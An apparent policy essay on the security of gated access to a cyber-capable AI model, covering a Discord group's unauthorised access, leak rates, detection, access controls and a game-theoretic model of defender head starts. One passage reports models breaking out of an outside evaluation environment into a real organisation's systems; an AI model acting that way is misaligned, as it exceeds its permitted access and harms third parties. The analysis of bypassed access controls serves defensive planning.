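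Two later leaks are suspected but unproven, and the attacks that followed were far more serious. In February 2021, Microsoft told its top-tier members about a critical flaw in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers then compromised more than 60,000 email systems, many in the last weekend of February, before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated at least two Chinese members, TechCentral reported.

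In 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft had notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first attacks came on 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Dustin Childs, of the security firm Trend Micro, thought a member had probably misused the information. But a researcher had already demonstrated the flaws at a hacking competition in May, so they could have leaked another way. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft spoke only of "multiple working theories".

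These cases allow a very rough estimate of how often vetted firms leak. If MAPP always had about 81 members, it had accumulated roughly 1,400 member-years by 2025. One confirmed leak gives a rate of about 0.07% per member per year, and including the two suspected ones raises it to about 0.2%. At those rates, a programme with 50 partners would have a 4% to 10% chance of a leak each year, which is far from inevitable. The true figure could be much higher, because the estimate counts only leaks that somebody noticed, and a former member told Bloomberg that participants might be passing details to their governments fairly often. The estimate is still the closest thing to a base rate in the public record.

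Microsoft's response to the SharePoint attacks also shows that a developer can reduce the risk without closing the programme. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They get a more general description, and only when the patch comes out. China has had such a law since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. Alibaba and Baidu are still on Microsoft's list of members, but their membership is now much less useful to an attacker.

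### The keys to xAI's unreleased models

One person with credentials can cause a leak. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed at least 60 private models by accidentally publishing a key on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the models included unreleased versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and others apparently trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. The models were for internal use, so the leak did not involve a partner programme. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team, and the code containing it disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

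For two months, anyone who came across the key could use the models. KrebsOnSecurity did not report any misuse, and xAI did not respond to its questions. In July, an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, published another xAI key that gave access to more than four dozen models, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

In both leaks, someone was careless with a key that gave access to far too much. A developer with a large staff will always employ some careless people, but it can limit how many models each key gives access to and how long the key lasts. If xAI's keys had expired after a day and covered only the models their holders needed, the same mistakes would have mattered much less.

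### From a Discord group to China

Lindner also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". His reasoning is that a well-funded intelligence service can do anything a group of hobbyists can do. But his conclusion also requires China to have wanted access to the model, found a way in and used it, all within about two weeks of the announcement.

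An intelligence service would have had a clear motive to seek access, but how it would have got in is less certain. The group relied partly on a member's genuine credential, and an intelligence service would have needed to steal one, recruit somebody who held one or find another route. A major state is well able to do this, but that doesn't show that one did. The MAPP cases give Lindner's inference some support, since they suggest that Chinese state hackers may have obtained gated information before. However, the suspected sources in those cases were Chinese companies subject to Chinese law, whereas all of Glasswing's named launch partners were American.

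The breach is a reason to think Chinese access more likely, though not certain, because it showed that the access controls were weaker than they appeared. Lindner offered no evidence beyond that inference, but the lack of public evidence does little to rule out Chinese access, since a competent spy would have avoided leaving any. Lindner was also unsure how much of the model's reputation was marketing, and if the danger was exaggerated, Chinese access would matter less.

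### From curious intruders to criminals

Stefanie Schappert, a journalist at Cybernews, was more worried about crime. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, asks readers to imagine the consequences if the next people through the same door were "actual criminals". (She puts the model's debut in February instead of April, but nothing in her argument depends on the date.)

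She is right that the access restrictions did not separate harmless users from harmful ones. If the group really kept to harmless tasks, it did so by choice. Criminals also had part of what they needed before the hobbyists did, because hackers stole the Mercor data. But as far as anyone knows, they lacked a suitable credential.

Criminals want to use models like this. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026, according to jcmunera. The median user had sought help with about 15 attack techniques, though fewer than 1% of the 793 were rated high or critical risks. Criminals can also come from inside the security industry. In April 2026, a US court sentenced two former incident-response professionals, whose industry helps companies deal with cyberattacks, to four years in prison for carrying out ransomware attacks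 themselves. Vetting has to screen for people like them as well as for hobbyists.

For Schappert's scenario to come true, though, the criminals must find a working credential while the access route is still open. They must then get the model to help with an attack before Anthropic notices, and the attack must be one they could not have carried out with their existing tools. The April breach is evidence only that an access route was open for about two weeks.

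### What a vendor's leak says about partners

Lindner's argument doesn't depend on a leak being certain. A developer that gives thousands of people access should expect a leak eventually and plan for it, and the precedents from Microsoft and xAI support that advice. But the April breach is weak evidence for his claim about the "elite group", because the access came from a vendor, and the contractor's chance of getting in would have been the same with 500 partners or none.

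The partners' own record at that point was too short to show much. Fifty organisations over two weeks amount to about two organisation-years. Even if one partner in ten leaked each year, two organisation-years would usually pass without a leak. It is still unknown whether partners also used the system that contained the faulty check. If they did, any of their employees might have been able to exploit it, and the breach would count more directly against the partner programme.

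The argument also estimates only the chance of a leak, not the chance of harm, which is what matters. If, for illustration, one leak in ten reached somebody who wanted to attack, and one in three of those people did damage before losing access, a 63% chance of a leak in a year would mean a 2% chance of harm. Leaks differ widely in how likely they are to cause harm. If the suspicions about Exchange are correct, the information went to people who were ready to use it, and the damage was enormous. In April, as far as anyone knows, the model went to hobbyists. A 2% chance of a sufficiently bad attack might still be too high, but a developer can reduce it both before and after a leak, above all by shortening the time an intruder has access.

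## Whether leaked access can be detected and withdrawn

Defenders of hosted access argue that a leak like April's is much less serious than the theft of a model because the intruders have no copy of the weights, their use leaves logs, and the developer can cut them off. All of this was probably true of Mythos Preview, but a developer has to discover intruders, for example by checking its logs, before it can cut them off. There is no public sign that Anthropic knew about the Discord group before Bloomberg did.

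### Weights, logs and the off switch

The weights seem to have stayed safe in April, and again in October, when outsiders got into Anthropic's own systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers' AI agents got in through third-party software. The researchers, from an organisation called Cathedral, saw meeting notes, pay details and internal chat messages. Anthropic said they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary. This is only mildly reassuring, since researchers demonstrating a way in have little reason to steal the company's most valuable files.

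Anthropic has also shown that it can reconstruct events at a vendor after the fact. Before reporting the July incidents, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems from the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. That is about one run in 47,000, too rare to find by reading a sample. But Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, which cannot shorten an intrusion that is already over.

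A developer can cut off access within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled commercial and public access within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, although some American partners in Project Glasswing kept their preview access. Most American customers lost the models too, even though the order covered only foreign nationals, which suggests that Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones. To remove an intruder without cutting off everyone else, a developer has to know which user is the intruder.

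### Fourteen days, at least

Dwell time is how long an intruder has access before the defender notices and removes them. If the source's date of 7 April is right, the Discord group had had access for 14 days when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. It reportedly still had access then, so 14 days is a minimum. The June shutdown suggests that Anthropic could have acted within hours of noticing, so the group probably went unnoticed for most of those two weeks.

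Anthropic probably learned of the breach from the press. Its statement that it was investigating "a report" fits this. Anthropic may instead have already spotted the group and been quietly watching it, but the source demonstrated the model live to reporters, so Anthropic would have had to let outsiders keep access to a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

Monitoring the content of prompts is unlikely to detect unauthorized users whose requests look harmless. But failed attempts to gain access can leave traces if they reach the developer's servers, and the group tried several strategies before one worked, according to the technology news site VKTR. Launch day was also an obvious time to watch for intruders. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, a software security firm, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders, much like a capture-the-flag exercise.

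Anthropic did better in October, at least by its own account. According to AiSeek, Anthropic's monitoring had picked up some of the Cathedral researchers' activity before they reported it, and the company closed the access the same day. The two incidents are not entirely comparable, because someone moving through personnel and sales systems is easier to notice than someone asking a model to build a website. But the October case shows that a dwell time of a day or less is realistic for some intrusions.

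### What the partners were told

The Glasswing partners were supposed to repair their systems while outsiders lacked the model, so they had reason to want to know that some outsiders had it. *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached*, an article the consultancy Infinum published the week the news broke, noted that Anthropic had not publicly confirmed whether it told partners directly. Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this since. The partners may have received a private warning, or they may have learned of the breach from the news.

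Infinum argues that the main security standards all advise companies to notify affected parties early and give details later, because partners cannot check their own systems for a problem they haven't heard about. It concedes that a false alarm about such a model would also be harmful. That concern might justify a day or two of silence while Anthropic checked a rumour. It was a much weaker reason for silence after 21 April, when the claim was already public and partners mainly needed to know whether it was true.

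Anthropic probably had little legal duty to say more. American rules require public companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days, but Anthropic was private. Infinum thinks the European Union's AI Act probably did require incident reports, but the European Commission could not enforce that part of the law until August 2026. The American rule may soon apply to Anthropic, which has since filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If it lists, it would have to disclose any breach that was important to investors.

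Anthropic's contracts may not require it to tell customers about this kind of breach. On its help pages, Anthropic promises to notify customers of breaches in line with their agreements and its data-processing terms. Terms of that kind normally protect the customer's data, so they might not apply when an outsider uses the model without touching anyone's data. After the July incidents, the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic when its internal rules require it to report an incident to affected parties and the government. He repeated the request in a follow-up letter published by his office. A Glasswing partner could reasonably ask the same question about the April breach.

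### What a short leak can still cost

Cutting off access does not take back the flaws and exploits an intruder has already found, and the Discord group had two weeks to look for them. Mythos Preview turned a known flaw into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, according to VKTR. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about security at AI companies, reports that the time from a flaw's discovery to a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

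The harm from a leak depends on who got in, how long they stayed and what they ran. A rough formula for the expected number of exploits that reach hostile hands is

w × t × r

where w is the chance that the intruder wants to attack someone, t is the dwell time in days, and r is the number of exploits that a hostile intruder would make per day. Suppose that one intruder in ten is hostile and would make one exploit a day. A 14-day leak then yields 0.1 × 14 × 1 = 1.4 exploits on average, while a one-day leak yields 0.1. If the source told the truth about the Discord group, it made none at all, however long it stayed.

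The formula slightly overstates the benefit of fast removal. An intruder who expects to lose access would start with the most valuable targets, so more than a fourteenth of the damage is likely to happen on the first day. The formula still shows why dwell time deserves so much attention, because a developer can do a lot to shorten an intruder's stay even though it cannot choose who breaks in.

Logs can also help limit the harm after the intruder has gone. If the developer has kept the prompts and answers, and reads them before the intruder uses the flaws it found, it can warn the software's makers in time to fix them. Anthropic has not said whether it checked the group's use in this way.

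### Controls that would have changed the result

A developer can build many access controls into the server itself, and most of those that would have helped in April are standard products, several of which Underhill listed the day after the news broke. Other controls are rules that depend on people following them, such as a clause telling contractors not to look for unreleased models. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, was right about these rules when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail".

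The most direct remedy is to require a separate permission for each model, an authorisation check that was probably missing or too broad in April. Someone who guesses the right model name would then get an error message. This would inconvenience partners very little, apart from a wait whenever a new model comes out while an administrator requests access. But if the contractor already had permission to evaluate Mythos Preview, the check would have made no difference.

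Named accounts help with that case. If each person signs in individually instead of sharing one key for the whole firm, the developer can see in the logs who did what and can remove one person without disconnecting their colleagues. The partner has to tell the developer who is on its security team and promptly report every departure. The partner also needs a separate arrangement for automated programs, which run without a person signing in.

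A named account is still easy to lend if it needs only a password. A hardware-bound credential is harder to share because its secret stays inside a chip in a work laptop or a small plug-in key. At each sign-in, the server sends a new number, and the chip signs it to prove that it holds the secret. A friend in another city cannot use the account without the device, and nobody can accidentally publish the secret on GitHub. But partners must buy and replace the devices, and staff who lose one cannot work until a new one arrives.

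Short-lived credentials would have limited the damage from xAI's published keys. A stricter version, called just-in-time access, gives people permission when a task begins and removes it when the task ends. If the contractor's evaluation work was over by April, this would have removed the contractor's access before the breach. However, a search for flaws in a large program can run for days, and it stops halfway if its credential expires and nobody has automated the renewal.

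Separate vendor environments are meant to keep a mistake at a vendor from spreading. Anthropic said the environment in April was already separate from paying customers' systems, according to Particle.news. If so, the separation may have protected the customers, but the group could still reach the model from the vendor's side. A better arrangement would give each vendor an environment containing only the models it is currently testing. This matters because evaluators often need more dangerous versions than customers get. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that versions without safeguards are common in evaluation settings, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards on the models in the July incidents. Under this arrangement, the vendor may have to work without its usual tools, and the developer pays for the extra systems.

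Rate limits cap how much an account can use in a given period. They reduce r in the formula above, though they keep nobody out. If an exploit costs about $2,000 to make, an account with a daily limit of $500 could produce one every four days at most, or three in two weeks. Rate limits hurt defenders more than any other control does, because checking millions of lines of code requires very heavy use. The limits suit vendors better, since a developer usually knows roughly how much testing it has ordered.

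Alerts can flag sign-ins that differ from a person's usual device, location, working hours or choice of model. They don't depend on the content of prompts, so they would have had the best chance of catching the group if its members connected from their own computers. An account opening a model for the first time on launch day, without an assignment to test it, should have stood out. Such alerts also produce false alarms, because staff travel, change laptops and work at night. Every partner would need somebody available to confirm that an odd sign-in was genuine, and some employees will dislike having a supplier track where they work.

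Most of these burdens are modest for a few dozen organisations, but they would be harder on a volunteer who maintains open-source software alone.

### What Anthropic has required since

Anthropic has since tightened some of its rules, though it has not presented the changes as a response to the April breach. It first released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It did this through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government, and planned a broader programme for later.

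By September the next version, Mythos 5.1, had no sign-up page and was open only to American organisations. mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, says organisations had to ask their account team at Anthropic, Amazon or Google, or go through a vetting programme for cyberdefenders or life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, directs applicants to expanded versions of the two vetting programmes. Anthropic's help pages say the restrictions also apply when a customer uses the model through another company's cloud.

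Anthropic also prepared to check individual users' identities, with a privacy policy revision, due to take effect in July, that allowed it to collect images of their government identity documents. It seems to have made this change because of the June export order, which made nationality matter, rather than the April breach. Identity checks make it harder to open an account under a false name, but they do much less to stop someone from opening an account under their own name and lending it to others.

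The largest change is that Anthropic stores prompts to Mythos-class models for 30 days by default. Customers of its earlier models could ask it to store none. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic said it wanted the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, and would not train models on it. Automated systems check the data first, and Anthropic records any access by a human reviewer in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

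Keeping prompts for thirty days would have been enough to cover the whole of the April breach as it stood when Bloomberg published. In a leak like xAI's, however, the first month of prompts would have been deleted before anyone started looking. Keeping prompts for longer is also risky, because those a bank sends to a flaw-finding model may describe holes in the bank's systems, which makes a store of them worth stealing.

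Customers disliked the storage rule. iTnews reports that some regulated industries need to be able to opt out, and Mowshowitz lists Fable's "data retention issues" among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the compromise that followed in September, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain the customer's data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers it as an alternative to the 30-day default. But investigators presumably have less to read afterward, so the automated monitoring has to catch misuse as it happens.

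These rules apply to customers and would not by themselves have stopped a vendor's contractor. On the vendor side, Anthropic acknowledged in August that the summer's incidents reflected "a failure of operational security". It blamed the July incidents on a misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Stronger intruders

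The Discord group was a weak opponent, with one contractor's access and a good guess. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that managed access "only works if the models themselves can be secured". They write that restricting a model to a few defenders makes it a more attractive target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. They want the US government to help protect the model's weights and the sensitive data that such programmes produce, including information about flaws found in federal networks.

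The claim is too strong if "secured" means that nobody unauthorised ever gets in. A developer that removes an intruder within an hour has kept most of what it was trying to protect. The claim is much closer to the truth for model weights, because a single theft is permanent.

The usual yardstick for that kind of security comes from RAND, an American research institute, which defines levels by the strength of the attacker that a system can withstand. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives these definitions of the top three:

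| RAND security level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The leading AI companies are at roughly level 3, according to the essay's estimate, which is one writer's judgement and not the result of an audit. That level would leave them exposed to a determined intelligence service. Anthropic has adopted some measures from level 4, according to the essay, such as allowing only approved programs to run on protected machines. It also limits how fast data can leave its network. Weights are enormous files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to get caught.

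The estimate seems inconsistent with the April breach, since a company at level 3 should be able to stop an insider and a few hobbyists. The essay may be too generous. Or the level may be about right for the weights but a poor measure of the security of hosted access, where the server has to send the model's answers out to users. Limiting outgoing data to slow down copying of the weights would not have stopped the group from using Mythos Preview, because the answers to their prompts were tiny compared with the weights.

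## Why a temporary head start can help, and what a leak does to it

A developer that cannot keep every intruder out may still have good reason to restrict a model, because the restriction doesn't have to last. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If the restriction only needs to give defenders time to finish their repairs before that happens, a leak could ruin the plan if it came on the first day but would do little harm once the repairs were done.

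### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why such a restriction can only be temporary. The best models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Hacking a power grid requires a fixed level of skill, so the number of people who can get a model with that skill keeps growing.

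Keeping such a model from criminals for good would require watching more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land. She recommends using the adaptation buffer instead, which is the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

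A gate lengthens the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before any model has it. Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. For example, somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any leak.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) starts from the same trend and sorts preparations by when they take effect. Some discourage dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, some block or reduce the initial harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. Glasswing's patches mostly block harm, since they make attacks fail but don't stop anyone from attempting them.

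A buffer also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon note that it delays useful products, makes a developer's claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with the best models and those without. They compare a buffer whose extra time goes unused to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had effective protection.

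The case for a head start depends on the assumption that attackers would benefit first if both sides got the model on the same day. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) thought this was possible. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they expected defenders to gain more in the long run, as defenders had with fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to find crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers too, but they became a standard defensive tool. The researchers were less confident about the transition, when attackers might have the advantage if developers released models carelessly.

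### A game about release dates

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models this argument as a game that can be solved mathematically. It starts from existing security practice, in which someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after a deadline, commonly 90 days. The delay protects users if attackers don't already know about the flaw, don't rediscover it before the patch is ready, and need some time to turn the patch into an exploit. AI models make all three conditions less likely to hold, so the paper studies the earlier decision of when to give defenders and attackers the model that finds the flaws.

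The game's players are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a window W, the number of rounds during which only the defender has the new model. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the others respond to it. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week.

The defender must find each flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install the patch gradually, at about 11% of all systems per week, so full protection takes another nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues took this rate from an industry average of 63 days to fix a known flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the patched program with the old one, without having found the flaw first.

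Each player can attempt one step on one flaw per week, and the chance of success depends on which AI model the player has. An attacker with Mythos Preview has an estimated 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of building an exploit for it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, the chances are 22% and 14%. The damage from an attack equals the share of systems still unpatched, so an attack three weeks after the patch ships does about 67% as much damage as one before any systems are patched.

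The laboratory's choice determines which model each side has at each point:

| Laboratory's choice | Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release (W = 0) | New throughout | New throughout | 0 |
| Pre-release (W = 1 to 48) | New throughout | Old until round W, then new | W |
| Embargo | Old throughout | Old throughout | 48 |

The capability gap is the difference between what the defender's and the attacker's models can do at a given time. In the game, only a pre-release opens this gap, and it closes at round W.

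Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards. They work out each side's best move in the last week, use that to find the best moves in the week before, and continue to the start. They can then calculate the laboratory's payoff for every possible window:

U = defender welfare − c × rounds withheld

Defender welfare is the expected damage from attacks plus 0.05 for each action the defender takes, counted as a negative number. The delay cost, c, is what the laboratory loses by withholding the model for one more week. Landolt and colleagues also set it at 0.05, a twentieth of the damage from one attack on completely unpatched software. The laboratory picks the window with the highest U.

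### Why better models for both sides don't help

Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and improved it from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

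Their capability estimates help to explain the result. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these rough averages, which leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch:

| Model that both sides have | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
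| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker gains more. With Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships, and users still need nine weeks to install it, because a better model doesn't speed up installation in the game. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to having fewer steps, but that explains only part of it, because the defender would ship the patch before the attacker was ready with either of the two oldest models. The newer models also improved faster at attacking than at defending, especially at building exploits.

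Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found a similar effect with a different method. They modeled unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and a flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. When AI made flaws appear, attackers work and defenders work four times as fast, the average queue length stayed the same, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When the defenders did not speed up, exploits rose to 13.23.

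This supports the case for a capability gap less than it seems. The fourfold rise follows almost directly from the assumption that four times as many flaws appear, because attackers exploited about 41% of the flaws both before and after. Without faster defenders, the share was 66%. If much of what AI finds comes from a limited stock of old flaws, new discoveries should eventually slow, and giving both sides the same model would look less harmful than in these figures.

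### The best window for Mythos Preview

The defender does much better when the attacker's model is a generation behind. In the game, if the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, defender welfare rises from −13.22 to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26. On the simple averages above, the defender then takes 10 weeks to ship a patch, while the attacker takes 12 to build an exploit.

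Mythos Preview was considerably ahead of the public models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing's measured effects, cites a test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time scored 40.7 and 38.1.

When attackers and defenders compete over two flaws, the laboratory's best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weekly rounds, or 168 days. Compared with public release, this improves defender welfare by 3.48 and reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the delay penalty of 0.05 per round, or 1.2 in total, leaves a net gain of 2.28. The benefit of waiting shrinks over time. The first 24 weeks add an average of 0.145 each, but a 25th would add no more than 0.05, since otherwise the laboratory would have chosen a longer window.

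With only one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues solved that version 150 times, each time drawing capability rates at random from around their estimates, and a pre-release was the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of cases. The average welfare gain was 2.17, though in 10% of cases it was 0.66 or less.

The results for older models are a reason for caution. When Landolt and colleagues ran the same test on o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI released to everyone in 2025, a pre-release was best in 87% of cases, with a median window of 25 weeks. Few people would have thought it sensible to keep o4-mini from the public for half a year. The game may set the delay cost too low or exaggerate how much a small improvement in a model helps attackers.

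Anthropic's timetable doesn't match the game neatly. Twenty-four weeks from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, after nine weeks, on 9 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. As long as these safeguards worked, the public could use the general model while its hacking skills stayed restricted. The game does not include this option, which should make delay much less harmful because most customers no longer have to wait.

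### How much weight the numbers can bear

Landolt and colleagues took the capability rates from a panel of five personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rather than from measurements or human experts. The personas estimated the chance of success for each step from public test results and the developers' descriptions of each model. Five personas played by one model probably share its blind spots, so the spread of their answers may understate the uncertainty. This also weakens the 95% figure, which relies on that spread.

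Landolt and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. The defender in their game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker wants only to do damage and ignores the cost of attacking, so the game gives an upper limit on harm. It covers a single generation of models and leaves out competition between laboratories. They could not determine from public data how much a laboratory loses by delaying, so the best window depends on the value they chose. They also had no real software rollout to check the conversion from rounds to weeks against. They therefore present the game as support for releasing to defenders first, not as a reliable estimate of how long the window should be.

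Some measurements suggest that the panel underestimated the gap. Carlini and colleagues tested how often the models could turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. The panel's rates for building an exploit, 14% and 26%, differ by less than a factor of two. A skilled attacker can make up for some of a weaker model's failures, but the head start may still have been worth more than the game suggests.

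The game's attacker is probably also too slow. With Mythos Preview, it gets one attempt a week at turning a patch into a working exploit, with a 29% chance of success. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) had Mythos Preview work backwards from 18 security patches for Firefox and 21 for Windows. It built eight working exploits for each program. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The model failed on more than half of the patches, so success doesn't depend only on time, but when it succeeded it needed hours.

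Users can't install patches that quickly. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in an organisation, and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker with Mythos Preview could use the patches to find ways into systems that haven't installed them yet, so it is useful to keep the model from attackers for a while after the patches ship.

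A head start also helps little if defenders cannot repair the flaws they find. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) shows that the backlog grows whenever confirmed flaws arrive faster than an organisation can fix them. If a team can repair 10 flaws a week and its new model finds 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and a longer head start doesn't solve the problem.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made the discovery of flaws eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity reduced overall risk more than separating the systems did, and doing both worked best. The paper's abstract suggests that separation can matter more in networks with a few central hubs, but in the results for such a network, repairs still reduced risk more. Landolt and colleagues likewise found that the speed of writing and testing patches most affected whether attacks succeeded. Developers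 who want the most from a gate should therefore help their partners with repairs as well as giving them a model that finds flaws.

### Adding a leak to the game

Landolt and colleagues do not consider leaks. The calculation below adds a leak to their game and is not one of their results.

Suppose that the laboratory plans a window of 24 weeks, but a capable attacker gets the new model in round L. From then on, the attacker succeeds at the new model's rates, just as if the window had ended at L. The laboratory still withholds the model from everybody else, so it pays the delay cost for all 24 weeks:

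U = defender welfare from a window of L rounds − 0.05 × 24

If the leak happens at launch, L is 0 and defender welfare is the same as under public release. The gain of 3.48 disappears, but the laboratory still pays the delay cost of 1.2, so it would have done better to release the model to everyone. If there is no leak, the window beats public release by 2.28. When the chance of a launch-day leak to a capable attacker is q, the expected advantage of the window is

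(1 − q) × 3.48 − 1.2

This is positive if q is below 1 − 1.2/3.48, or about 66%. A gate can therefore be worth having even if it is more likely than not to fail on the first day. In the earlier example of 2,000 users, the chance of any leak over about the same period was below 40%, and only some leaks would reach a capable attacker.

The 66% figure depends on three simplifications: a single attacker, a leak that happens at launch or never, and the costs Landolt and colleagues chose. If delay cost twice as much, the same 24-week window would stop being worthwhile at a leak risk of 31%. At nearly three times the cost, it would not be worthwhile even with no risk of a leak.

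A developer that expects leaks should plan a shorter restriction, as it could in response to higher costs. It bears the cost of the delay whether or not the model leaks, but gets the benefit only if the model doesn't leak. A 50% chance of a launch-day leak therefore affects the choice of restriction length in the same way as doubling the cost of delay. A shorter restriction would probably still be worthwhile at a leak risk somewhat above 66%.

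Assuming there is only one attacker makes leaks look worse than they usually are. Public release gives the model to every attacker, whereas a leak may give it to a single group. If a launch-day leak destroyed only half of the welfare gain, the head start would still beat public release by 0.54, even if the leak were certain.

On the other hand, the game has only one defender, who always has the new model. In reality, a leak could give the model to an attacker while most hospitals and water companies still lacked it, whereas a public release would have given it to them too. The defender in the game also knows about the leak immediately. A real defender who believed that attackers had only the older model might delay an urgent patch. A secret leak could therefore do more harm than a public release, which is another reason to warn partners early.

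The timing of a leak matters because the benefit builds up over the window. A leak in week 23 would reduce it very little, since the defender would already have had almost all of the planned head start. Removing the intruder also helps, because they then have to go back to an older model.

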